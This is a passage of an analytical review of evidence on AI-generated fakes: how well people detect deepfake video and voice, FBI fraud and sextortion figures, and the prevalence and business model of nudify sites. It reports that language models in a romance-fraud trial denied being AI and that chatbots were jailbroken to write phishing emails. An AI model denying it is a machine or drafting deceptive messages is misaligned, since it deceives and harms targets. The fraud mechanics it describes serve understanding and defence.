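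Detection rates varied widely between generators. The students caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and 47.5% of those from Veo 3.1. The lowest rate was 25.2%, for clips that LTX 2.3, an open-weight model, generated from a frame of real footage. The students also called 24% of the real clips fake, so they essentially could not tell these LTX clips from real ones. Sarfraz and colleagues had used an earlier LTX model for the animated pictures that their viewers caught easily. Some of that difference probably reflects progress in the models, although the clips also showed different things.

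The paper's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, overstates the result for the fakes as a whole. Students called 52.6% of the fakes "fake", compared with about 24% of the real clips. Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% as barely above chance, but students who couldn't tell the difference would have said "fake" equally often for both. The students' d′ works out at about 0.8, slightly better than in the test by Xue and colleagues.

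The same students also judged fakes from two older collections, in which software had mostly altered or animated faces. They caught 74.5% and 69.8% of those, with almost the same accuracy on real clips. Since the viewers and the rules stayed the same, this is good support for the 2026 report's view that fakes have become harder to recognise. However, the older fakes were also of a different type, so the gap doesn't measure the progress of any one technique.

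### Does sound give fake videos away?

The 2026 report adds, without citing a source, that fakes combining video, sound and text seem easier to detect than text or audio alone. This may be based on an experiment by Groh and colleagues on political speeches, which Barrington and colleagues summarise. People were right at least 80% of the time with both picture and sound, and less often with sound alone. But most people know how famous politicians talk and what they tend to say, and they don't have that advantage with a stranger.

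*Real or Synthetic?* (2026) found something similar. Its 36 observers had to choose between real and AI-generated clips, and they were most accurate when they could see the picture. But fake audio isn't always hard to detect. In the review by Diel and colleagues, average accuracy was slightly higher for audio than for video. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), which tested 80 people in person, found that hard-of-hearing participants reached 90% on fakes that altered only the sound, about the same as hearing participants.

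People can still miss fakes when they have both sound and picture. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, online workers watched 96 videos, some with altered sound, altered pictures or both. They rarely doubted the authentic videos but missed many of the manipulations. Pooling ten judgments per video didn't help with the fakes that most workers had missed.

The report's remark is plausible for speeches by well-known people but unproven as a general rule. Adding sound to a fake video creates more room for mistakes, such as lips that don't match the words. The tests by Xue, Sarfraz and Shykula and their colleagues all used silent clips, so they don't measure how often current generators make such mistakes.

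### The habit of answering "real"

Truth bias is the tendency to take content as real unless something raises suspicion. For someone with no bias, the percentage of fakes they call real and the percentage of real items they call real add up to 100, however accurate that person is. A total above 100 means a bias towards answering "real". Values of d′ marked "about" come from the group averages.

| Test | Fakes called real | Real items called real | Total | d′ |
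|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 39% | 67% | 106 | about 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 58% | 62% | 120 | 0.10 |
| Ivory and colleagues, clones | 49% | 56% | 105 | 0.20 |
| Müller and Choong, AI voices | 29% | 64% | 93 | about 0.9 |
| Ivory and colleagues, faces | 43% | 74% | 117 | 0.85 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, faces | 69% | 67% | 136 | about 0 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, videos | 50% | 75% | 125 | about 0.7 |
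| Sarfraz and colleagues, videos | 43% | 64% | 107 | about 0.5 |
| Xue and colleagues, videos | 38% | 63% | 101 | 0.66 |
| Shykula and colleagues, videos | 47% | 76% | 123 | about 0.8 |

In most of these tests, people were biased towards answering "real", sometimes strongly. Sarfraz and colleagues report a general bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic, but their figures don't show one. In the test by Xue and colleagues, the bias towards "real" was too small to distinguish from zero.

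The players of Müller and Choong's game are the exception, because they leaned towards "fake". In 2021, players had leaned neither way. Müller and Choong think listeners have grown more sceptical of recorded speech. They may be right, but better fakes in the newer game could also have made its real recordings seem doubtful, without any wider change in attitudes. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners accepted 81% of the human recordings when the alternatives were generic AI voices, but 62% of the same recordings when the alternatives were clones.

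Exposure to fakes can also make people doubt real material. In *seeing is not believing*, an experiment with 100 people, some participants first watched clearly labelled AI-generated videos. They then reported more doubt about whether later human-made videos were authentic, and less confidence in their own judgment.

### Does training help?

Short training does very little to help people recognise fake voices. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, played 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of stories labelled as human or AI. Afterwards, the participants' brain activity differed between human and AI speech, but they were barely better at telling the two apart. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, let some listeners hear example fakes before the test. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect,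 those listeners scored 75.5 and the others 73.8.

Practice with feedback seems to work slightly better. Müller and Choong's players learned the right answer after every clip. Their accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15 rounds, levelling off after about 20. Part of that gain may have come from less accurate players dropping out, since only 136 of the 1,768 players were left by round 50.

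Training people to spot fake faces has had mixed results. Högemann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people scored 48% without training and 59% after training that pointed out flaws in AI images. Ivory and colleagues mention other training that left accuracy unchanged but made people more sceptical. Such training might look successful if judged only by the fakes people caught, because sceptical people reject more real faces as well as more fake ones. Developers also keep removing the flaws that people are taught to look for.

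These results don't rule out that people can become expert at spotting fakes. The readers who were good at recognising AI-written articles had worked with such text regularly, which gave them far more experience than 12 minutes of labelled stories could. The closest comparison in Müller and Choong's game is weak. Players who gave themselves the top rating for computer skills scored about four percentage points higher than the rest. A fair test would need people who work with synthetic voices or video every day.

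### Outside the laboratory

In most of these experiments, as in the Turing tests, researchers told people to look for fakes. Ivory and colleagues therefore think that truth bias may be stronger in everyday life, and Barrington and colleagues add that people may pay less attention to a voice outside an experiment.

*Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes* (2026) used eye tracking and found that people look at a video differently when they are asked to work out whether it is fake. Whether the video was AI-generated made no significant difference to where they looked.

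A test can avoid the problem by not mentioning fakes to participants. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), a later version of the warning-label study by Lewis, Vu and colleagues, participants watched five videos without any warning. For some participants, one of the five was a deepfake. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary and, if so, in which video. The 2026 report puts accuracy without a warning at 10.7%, far below the detection rates in the tests above. That figure is based on one deepfake from several years ago, so it is a poor estimate of how many fakes people miss today, but it suggests that the gap between warned and unwarned viewers could be large.

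Laboratory tests also contain a far higher share of fakes, usually about half, than most people are likely to meet. If only 10 out of 1,000 clips were fake, a viewer who performed like the students in Shykula and colleagues' study would catch about five of the fakes and wrongly flag about 238 real clips. Only 2% of the flagged clips would be fake. When fakes are that rare, it is reasonable to take most clips as real.

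In other ways these tests are harder than everyday life. Participants can't look up who posted a video, ask a caller something only the real person would know, or hang up and ring back on a number they already have. Outside the tests, people can make these checks even if they can't tell a cloned voice from the real one.

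## How do criminals use AI fakes for fraud and blackmail?

Most frauds that use AI fakes follow methods that existed before the technology. A criminal poses as someone the victim trusts, gives a reason to hurry or keep quiet, and asks for money or access. AI generates the face, the voice or the conversation. In blackmail with fabricated sexual images, by contrast, the victim knows the picture is fake and pays to stop other people from seeing it.

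The 2026 report's evidence on these crimes is mostly warnings and collected cases. It cites an FBI notice from June 2023, which warns that criminals turn ordinary photographs into sexual images for blackmail, and another from December 2024, which lists ways fraudsters use AI-generated text, pictures, voices and video. Neither notice estimates how often this happens. The report also cites *Automating Deception* (Moseley, 2025), an Alan Turing Institute study of romance fraud.

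The 2026 report's statement that executives have authorised transfers of millions is based partly on *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), in which Marchal, Xu and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, sorted about 200 incidents by tactic. They found the incidents in news coverage, which favours dramatic cases. Some of the report's other sources are older than today's tools. It cites *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* (Bateman, 2020), which assesses scenarios, on identity theft, and a 2020 threat assessment by Europol and partners on scams. Such sources can show that a scheme exists or could exist, but not how much money criminals take with it.

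The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) provides newer official figures, based on about a million complaints filed with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. It was the first edition to include losses from AI-related cases, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). A complaint counts as AI-related if it contains a reference to AI, whether or not anyone has confirmed that the criminals used it.

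### Impersonated executives

Some criminals target employees who can move a company's money. Usually, the criminal takes over or imitates the email account of a manager or supplier and asks for an urgent transfer. This email scam predates generative AI, but AI can write the emails, and a cloned voice or faked video call may persuade an employee who hesitates.

In early 2024, Hong Kong police reported a fraud against the engineering firm Arup. A finance employee had received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected fraud until joining a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fakes. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million), and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Police believed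 the criminals had prepared the fakes in advance from existing footage, so the people on screen could give orders but probably couldn't have answered an unexpected question.

A call to head office before the first transfer would have stopped the fraud. The employee looked for confirmation but relied on a meeting the criminals had set up.

Arup's case is famous partly because it is unusual. Victims reported losing $3.05 billion to this kind of fraud in 2025, according to the FBI, but only 135 complaints mentioned AI, and they accounted for $30.3 million, or 1%, of the losses. The average loss in those complaints was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 across all complaints about this kind of fraud, but a few very large thefts could explain the difference.

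### Relatives in distress

Fraudsters phone people, often older ones, and claim that a grandchild or other relative has had an accident, is under arrest or is being held for ransom. AI can imitate the relative's voice. A few seconds of the fake voice may be enough, since someone posing as a lawyer, police officer or kidnapper can do the rest of the talking.

Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023 about a call she had received that January. She was sure she heard her 15-year-old daughter sobbing, and then a man demanded $1 million, later reduced to $50,000. People with her reached her husband, the girl turned out to be safe, and DeStefano paid nothing. Her testimony is good evidence of the crime but weaker evidence that AI was used, because she inferred the cloning from how much the voice sounded like her daughter's.

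Frightened people can also mistake a stranger for a relative without any help from AI. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged 25 Canadians over a scheme that allegedly took more than $21 million from older Americans. According to the charges, callers in and around Montreal pretended to be grandchildren who needed bail money, and accomplices pretended to be their lawyers.

People who reported AI-related distress scams to the FBI claimed losses of just over $5 million in 2025. The true total could be higher, because victims who never suspected AI have no reason to mention it. It could also be lower, because some people fooled by an ordinary impostor may be embarrassed and prefer to blame AI.

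The scheme fails once the victim reaches the real relative, so callers try to keep people on the line and tell them not to speak to anyone else. In December 2025, the FBI warned that some fake kidnappers also send altered photographs or videos as "proof of life".

### Romance and investment fraud

These schemes take weeks or months, and labour is a large part of their cost. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of such operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had been trafficked, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers. The researchers also spoke to five people who had lost money.

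According to Gressel and colleagues, a scam has three stages. Workers first contact large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor or uninterested. They then spend weeks building a friendship or romance with the rest under a false identity, usually that of someone attractive and well-off. Once a victim trusts them, senior staff take over and steer the victim to a fake cryptocurrency investment platform. The platform shows fake profits and often lets the victim withdraw a little money, which makes a larger investment seem safe. When the victim tries to withdraw more, the platform demands fees or reports a fault.

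In a romance scam, AI can translate messages, write replies and produce photographs of the person the victim thinks they are talking to. A face-swap can let the scammer pose as that person on an occasional video call. In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance scam that had taken about US$46 million from men across Asia. The group used deepfakes to appear as attractive women on video calls and directed victims to a fake investment platform.

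A video call and a successful small withdrawal are therefore poor tests of whether the person and the investment are real. The scammer still has to persuade someone to send savings to a platform that only an online acquaintance has recommended, so asking an outsider about the platform is a better test. Other fraudsters also target people who have already lost money, offering to recover it for a fee.

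Losses reported to the FBI in investment fraud complaints mentioning AI came to $632 million, 71% of the AI-related total. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations, and others who promote fake investment clubs with synthetic videos of celebrities or chief executives. Reported losses from AI-related romance and distress scams together came to $19 million. The distinction between romance and investment fraud matters little to the victim, since a romance scam that ends on a fake trading platform could be classed as either, and each complaint gets only one category.

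### Identity theft against banks, employers and help desks

Here the criminal deceives an institution, such as a bank or a company's help desk, rather than the person whose identity is at stake.

Hong Kong police described a 2023 case in which criminals used eight lost identity cards to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts. On at least 20 occasions, they used deepfakes to pass facial recognition checks as the cards' owners. The owners were not involved and had no chance to notice a fake.

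Criminals can also target employers. The FBI describes applicants who disguise themselves in online job interviews, generally to get into a company's computer network rather than to earn the salary. Signs include lips that don't quite match the words, or a cough that can be heard but not seen. Losses reported in complaints about AI-related employment fraud came to almost $13 million, but if a fraudulent hire stole a company's database, the damage would be far greater than this category can show.

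Only 460 identity-theft complaints mention AI, with losses of $1.6 million. Public complaints are a bad way to measure this scheme, because a person who discovers an unknown loan in their name usually can't tell how the criminal passed the bank's checks, though the bank might know.

Criminals can also get into an account by deceiving its owner, which is easier. In 2025, the FBI received about 4,700 complaints about account takeovers by people posing as a bank's support staff, with losses of $360 million. The caller needs a phone and a plausible story, but doesn't have to imitate a particular person's voice.

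### Blackmail with fabricated images

Sextortion is blackmail in which the criminal threatens to publish intimate images of the victim. Usually, the criminal pretends to be a possible partner, persuades the victim to send a real intimate picture, and then demands money or more pictures. With a nudify app, the criminal can instead use AI to make a fake nude from an ordinary photograph, so someone who has never shared an intimate picture can now become a victim.

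In February 2025, Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old from Kentucky, received a message with an AI-generated nude image of himself and a demand for $3,000. He died by suicide soon afterwards. His parents told CBS News that they had not known about this kind of blackmail before his death.

The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025 and referred over 5,700 that involved minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American charity. Of the people who gave their age, 22,061 were in their twenties and 11,316 were under 20. The under-20s lost an average of about $115, compared with $2,400 for people aged 60 and over. But financial loss is a poor measure of harm to teenagers, because they often have little money and some blackmailers want more images instead.

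It is unclear how many of these cases involve fabricated images. Of roughly 89,000 complaints about extortion, sexual or not, 1,764 mention AI. Complainants aged 17 or under mentioned AI 355 times across all types of crime. Both numbers leave out victims who told nobody, and they include complaints in which AI was used in other ways, such as to write the threats.

INTERPOL (2026) reports that criminals are adding sextortion to romance and investment scams, often using scripts and AI-generated content. This gives them a second way to make money from a victim who refuses to invest or becomes suspicious.

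Better detection does little to stop blackmail with fake images. The threat can work even when the victim's friends would recognise the image as a fake, because the victim may doubt that they would, or may feel humiliated either way. The blackmailer relies on the victim being too ashamed to tell anyone, so telling a parent, a friend or the police takes away some of the blackmailer's power. Paying gives the criminal a reason to ask again, and the criminal still has the picture.

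### What official figures count as AI-related

The table sets the FBI's AI-related complaints against all complaints of the same type. "Romance" includes distress scams.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of this type | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3m | 1.0% |
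| Romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9m | 2.4% |
| Identity theft | 460 | 1.5% | $1.6m | 0.9% |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3m | 4.3% |

The AI label depends on what the complainant wrote, so the 4.3% in the last row doesn't measure the share of losses that AI caused. A victim who spent months talking to a chatbot without realising it would not be counted, and the FBI says many investment victims don't know how far AI was involved. A complaint about a fake fund that advertised AI-powered trading could be counted even if the fund's owners had never used AI. This may be one reason why investment fraud has the highest share in the table, though the FBI doesn't say what the references to AI were about.

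The FBI's breakdown by crime type also appears incomplete. Each complaint is supposed to have exactly one type, but the AI-related complaints listed by type add up to 13,496, almost 9,000 fewer than the total. The losses listed by type are also about $95 million below the total. The shares for individual crimes may therefore be too low.

People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints but 14% of those that mention AI. They may encounter AI less often or be less likely to suspect it. They still reported $352 million in AI-related losses, an average of about $112,000 per complaint. The FBI did not record AI references for this age group in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine.

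INTERPOL, the international police organisation, puts AI's contribution much higher. It announced in March 2026 that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, but gave no source. The number matches one from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments for police forces and businesses, and may well come from there. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026) presented the company's analysis to a US Senate committee two months before INTERPOL's announcement. Scams that had made visible cryptocurrency payments to Chinese vendors of face-swap software, deepfake tools or language models took an average of $3.2 million, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for scams that had not.

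This compares scams that bought from certain vendors with scams that didn't, and the groups probably differ in many other ways. For example, large, well-organised operations can afford more tools of every kind. Burns Koven also reports that scams using ready-made phishing kits were 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. A kit by itself is unlikely to multiply a scam's income by 688, and the same caution should apply to the 4.5 figure.

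Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers pay for AI tools through ordinary channels, which Chainalysis can't see, so the supposedly AI-free group must include some AI users. If AI does raise revenue, its true effect would be larger than the ratio suggests.

The global total that often appears beside such claims, $442 billion in 2025, covers all kinds of fraud. INTERPOL attributes the figure to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance. In a passage quoted in Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*, INTERPOL calls it "one estimate" and warns that under-reporting makes the cost of fraud hard to assess. Rediff's *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026) omits this warning and opens by presenting the figure as an established loss.

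A summary can also add an AI label that its source didn't use. Chainalysis estimated that cryptocurrency scams of all kinds had taken at least $14 billion in 2025, and that impersonation scams had grown by 1,400%. The OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), a machine-written entry in its database of AI incidents, attributed both the growth and the $14 billion to AI tools. The 2026 report takes its chart of rising incidents from the same database. One bad entry doesn't invalidate the chart, which counts incidents rather than dollars, but it is a reason not to treat each entry as a confirmed case of AI-enabled crime.

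### Experiments on phishing and romance fraud

Experiments avoid the labelling problem because the researchers know who or what wrote each message. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 participants in four groups and recorded who clicked on a link. Phishing emails try to trick the recipient into opening a harmful link or giving away information, and spear phishing emails are personalised.

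| Who wrote the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing emails, not personalised | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, including the research on each recipient | 54% |
| AI with some human help | 56% |

AI did as well as the experts, but the groups were small, about 25 people each if they were equal, so the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction. The big gap was between personalised and ordinary emails. Personalisation used to take a skilled person some time for each target, which made it too expensive for most mass fraud. If a model can do it automatically, far more people could receive the kind of email that half the participants clicked on.

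Heiding and Lermen later tested older adults in a study that Reuters also reported (*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, 2025). They sent phishing emails written by commercial chatbots to 108 senior volunteers in the United States, and 11% clicked. The two studies used different emails, so this result doesn't mean that older people are harder to fool than the participants in the first study. The experiment also didn't test human-written emails, so it shows that chatbots' emails can deceive older people but not whether they are more effective than emails written by a person.

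A click is only the start of most frauds. Romance fraud needs much more from the victim and lasts far longer than any of the Turing tests. Gressel and colleagues ran a longer trial, in which 22 participants exchanged messages for seven days with two partners they believed to be human. One was a human operator, and the other was a language model set up to imitate a person's texting habits.

Participants trusted the model more than the human operator, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). They complied with 46% of the model's requests, compared with 18% of the operator's. This is more worrying than the phishing result because here the model was more effective than the human.

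The trial was small, however, and the result depends partly on how good the human operators were. A professional scammer with quotas to meet and a tested script might do better than someone playing the part for a week. The trial covered the stages in which a scammer builds trust, but it did not test whether anyone would hand over their savings. In real operations, senior staff handle that step.

Asking a chat partner whether they are an AI does not protect targets. When Gressel and colleagues tested commercial models as chat partners, the models denied being machines.

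### New crime or cheaper crime?

One view is that AI makes existing crimes easier to commit. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that the deception itself hasn't changed, but that AI has removed a limit on how many people a scam network can target at once. Previously, a person had to hold each conversation in the victim's language.

Through interviews, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff in one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar did the early work of finding victims and winning their trust. This work is mostly typing, often from a script, and a language model can do it. Insiders also reported that scam companies already use such models widely. However, the 87% figure comes from a single division, and it measures how much of the work AI could take over rather than how much it has.

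Chainalysis's data also support this, though they have weaknesses as evidence of cause. Scams with visible links to AI vendors received about nine times as many transfers per day as other scams and had about nine times the median daily revenue. Dividing revenue by transfers gives roughly $138 per transfer for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the rest, though this calculation mixes medians with averages. Burns Koven suggests that AI both makes the larger scams more persuasive and helps scammers manage more victims. The similar payment sizes fit the second explanation better, since more persuasive scammers would presumably get larger payments.

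Many people still work in scam compounds despite automation. UNICRI (2026), the United Nations' crime research institute, links at least 300,000 people to the compounds. INTERPOL says scam centres involve hundreds of thousands of people worldwide, many of them trafficked. Forced labour is cheap and existing methods are very profitable, so the syndicates may have little reason to automate quickly.

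The opposing view, that AI makes new crimes possible, is strongest for blackmail. Blackmailers used to need a real intimate image, the skill to fake one, or a bluff. Now they can target anyone with a photograph online, including children who have done nothing that safety lessons warn against. Even if the offence has the same legal name, it counts as new crime because it reaches people who were previously out of reach.

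The effect of live impersonation is less clear. Arup's employee doubted the scammers' email but was convinced by a fake meeting full of familiar colleagues, which an email could not have shown. Yet companies were losing billions to fake emails before anyone could fake a meeting, and they still are. Live impersonation probably adds some victims because it can overcome a careful employee's suspicions, but the 135 complaints to the FBI don't suggest that it has added many so far.

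Total losses don't show whether AI has increased fraud. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before most criminals could have used tools like ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. They grew by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. If AI had caused a sudden jump in fraud, growth should have sped up, but in percentage terms it slowed. In dollars, however, the last two increases were the largest of the five, at more than $4 billion each. The pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom may have inflated the earlier growth, and nobody knows what losses would have been without AI.

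More specific data could help distinguish between the two views. If AI mainly replaces labour, scam operations should need fewer workers for each dollar they steal, and each worker should handle more victims, while the average loss per victim stays about the same. If AI makes scams more convincing, a larger share of the people contacted should pay, or each victim should lose more. If it creates new crimes, police should see a growing share of victims whom older methods couldn't have reached, such as people blackmailed over images they never took. To collect this data, investigators would need to record what the AI did in each case and how they know, instead of whether the complaint mentions AI.

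Burns Koven reports that the money flowing into romance-based investment scams has fallen noticeably during the week-long Chinese New Year holiday since about 2022, and takes this as a sign that people in East and Southeast Asia run them. Language models can operate through the holiday, so if the dip shrinks over the next few years, that would suggest that machines are taking over the conversations. But the dip could persist even if they do, because money launderers take holidays too.

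## How common are sexual deepfakes of adults, and who is targeted?

Sexual deepfakes mostly show women, and the tools for making them are cheap and popular. The number of victims is much less clear. Of the 2026 report's three figures on the subject, only the 2.2% is a count of victims. The 96% is a share of the deepfake videos that one company found online in 2019, and the 15% is an average that covers scams and misinformation as well as pornography.

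### Where the 96% comes from

*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019. The researchers worked for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection technology. Of the videos, 96% were pornographic, with 13,254 hosted on websites devoted to deepfake pornography and 802 on mainstream pornography sites. The other 622 were not pornographic.

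The search method probably raised the pornographic share. Ajder and colleagues found the specialist pornography sites through Google and links on deepfake forums, and counted all the videos on them. On YouTube, a search for "deepfake" returned too many videos about deepfakes, so they counted only videos from channels that specialised in making deepfakes. They would have missed face-swap jokes on ordinary channels and anything people sent each other privately, pornographic or not. They also used only English-language sources.

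Even a perfect count of this kind couldn't show how many people are victims or how likely anyone is to become one. The share could still be 96% if there were a hundred times as many videos. The number of videos is also a poor guide to the number of victims, because the ten women who appeared most often each featured in more than 100 videos.

On the five largest specialist sites, everyone depicted was a woman and 99% worked in entertainment. South Korean pop singers made up a quarter. But Ajder and colleagues identified people's professions by looking up their names in Wikidata, a public database that mostly covers well-known people, which may partly explain the near-absence of private individuals. The count also excluded still pictures, such as those made with DeepNude, an app that "undressed" photographs of women and had about 95,000 active users in June 2019, the month it launched.

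Newer estimates are similar but no more reliable. Lazard, Capdevila and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, cite a 2023 report which found that 98% of deepfake videos were pornographic and that 99% of those targeted women. The report seems to be by Home Security Heroes, a consumer website. Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024), in *Behind the Deepfake*, quote the website's total of 95,820 deepfake videos and its claim that this was a 550% increase since 2019. The total is about six and a half times Deeptrace's, so the growth rate apparently compares counts by two organisations that may have searched in different ways.

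The 2023 estimate may also be the origin of the United Nations panel's 99%, which in that case should apply only to pornographic videos.

All these counts predate the video generators that became popular in 2025. People now use those generators to make clips of every kind, so the pornographic share of deepfakes could have fallen even if the number of sexual deepfakes rose.

### What the 15% measures

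Bengio and colleagues state that 15% of UK adults report having seen deepfake pornographic images, but the survey they cite gives a figure of 18.8%.

Sippy and colleagues surveyed 1,403 UK adults in May and June 2024, in a sample matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. They asked whether people had personally encountered each of six types of deepfake, three of which were harmful. Of those three, 18.8% of respondents had encountered deepfake pornography, 9% a deepfake that imitated someone they knew to defraud them, and 15.8% some other potentially harmful deepfake, such as health misinformation. The average of the three figures is 14.5%, which appears in the paper's summary as 15% of people reporting exposure to "harmful deepfakes, including deepfake pornography". Someone reading quickly could easily take the 15% to refer to pornography alone.

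The 18.8% is also uncertain, because respondents had to judge for themselves whether what they had seen was fake and whether the person in it had consented. In the same survey, Sippy and colleagues tested people's memory of political deepfakes by mixing actual deepfakes with invented examples. On average, 9.1% of respondents said they remembered the actual ones and 3.5% said they remembered the invented ones. The survey did not include this check for pornography. Some people may have reported seeing a deepfake when they hadn't, while others may have mistaken one for real or chosen not to mention it.

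Men and younger people were more likely to report having seen deepfake pornography. Women were much more likely to fear becoming a target of it, and about a quarter of all respondents were somewhat or very fearful. The survey doesn't measure how many people make sexual deepfakes. The 8% in its title are people who had made a deepfake of any kind, including for fun or teaching.

### How many people are victims?

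Umbach and colleagues' ten-country survey is the best available source on how common sexual deepfakes of adults are, although it counts only victims who know about the images. Of more than 16,000 respondents, 2.2% (roughly 350 people) said that someone had used AI to make intimate images of them without their consent, and 1.8% admitted to doing something of this kind to someone else.

A 2019 survey by Flynn and colleagues produced a much higher number. According to Sippy and colleagues' summary, it asked 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in Britain, Australia and New Zealand about "deepfake and digitally altered" images, and 11.3% said that someone had created such an image of them without their consent. The number is probably higher because the question also covered ordinary photo editing, such as pasting a face onto someone else's body. Sexual deepfakes are unlikely to have become five times rarer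 while the tools became easier to use.

In another multinational survey, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), almost a quarter of respondents had experienced some form of abuse involving intimate images. Threats to share images were the most common form and digitally altered images the least common, so most of this abuse evidently didn't depend on AI at the time of the survey.

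Victims of fakes are especially likely to be unaware of them, because an abuser needs only an ordinary photograph. A woman who doesn't know that a colleague keeps a fake nude of her on his phone will truthfully answer "no" in a survey. The 2.2% figure is therefore probably lower than the true share of people who appear in such images.

In Flynn and colleagues' survey, men reported higher overall rates of victimisation than women, as well as higher rates of perpetration. Yet the videos on the sites that Deeptrace studied showed only women. These findings could both be correct. A website's contents reflect what its audience wants to watch, and one actress can appear in hundreds of videos. A survey would count her once, the same as a man whose friends pasted his head onto a naked body as a joke, or who received a fake nude of himself from a blackmailer.

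Women appear to be the subjects of nearly all published sexual deepfakes. The share of men among private victims is uncertain and may not be small.

### How nudify sites make money

In 2019 the typical sexual deepfake put a celebrity's face on a pornographic performer's body. Today's nudify sites let customers upload a photograph of anyone. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 popular, easy-to-find sites, 19 of which specialised in undressing women. Some also offered to show the person in a sexual position. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, notes that Gibson and colleagues examined what the sites offered but not the pictures customers made.

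The largest recent count comes from *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation based in London. It covers 181 websites that together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, including 9 million to the busiest site. These figures don't show how many images were made or how many people were victims. Someone who tries three sites may be counted three times, and some of the sites are general image editors or face-swap tools that lack safeguards, so not every visitor came to make a nude image of someone.

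ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* gave almost 21 million visits for May 2025. That count covered only 31 sites and measured visits instead of visitors, so comparing it with the other number doesn't show whether demand has grown, though it may well have.

Most sites give away a few pictures and then charge, sometimes as little as $1 per image. Ajder and colleagues found copies of DeepNude offered at the same price in 2019, but the pictures are now far more realistic, and customers need no technical skill.

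**Promotion.** According to ISD, more than half of visits to the ten busiest sites came from people who went straight to the address, and another quarter came from search engines. Social media accounted for 3.6% and display advertising for 2.7%. Many direct visitors are presumably returning customers, so advertising may matter more for attracting new ones than its small share suggests. Some sites also pay commission to people who send them customers through tracked links.

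Large technology companies have struggled to keep nudify tools and ads for them off their platforms. ISD found over 600 identical ads for nudify tools that Facebook and Instagram had shown to UK users between April and July 2025, although Meta, which owns both, had promised to act against them. In March 2026, ISD could still easily find nudify apps by searching Apple's and Google's app stores, but by June the same searches no longer brought them up.

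Many sites display the logos of well-known payment companies but send customers through a cryptocurrency intermediary, which avoids the checks a bank would make. On the messaging service Telegram, bots that make fake nudes mostly take Telegram Stars, a currency users can buy through the Apple and Google app stores. Apple and Google can therefore handle payments for services they would not allow in their stores.

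A fairly small number of connected operators run many of the nudify sites, often with shared hosting and branding. The sites also rely on mainstream suppliers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit of 85 nudify sites by the publication Indicator, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Indicator estimated that the business was worth over $36 million.

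These suppliers have more power over the sites than one might expect from the small sums. MrDeepFakes, the best-known deepfake pornography site, had more than 650,000 users when it closed in May 2025. It announced that a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently and that it had lost too much data to continue. DeepNude's creators, by contrast, took it offline themselves within days of its launch, but people had already downloaded the program and went on sharing and selling copies.

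### Models made to depict one person

Nudify sites alter an existing photograph, but an image model adapted to a particular person can produce any number of new pictures of them, in any setting. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) looked for such models on Civitai and Hugging Face, two websites where developers share AI models.

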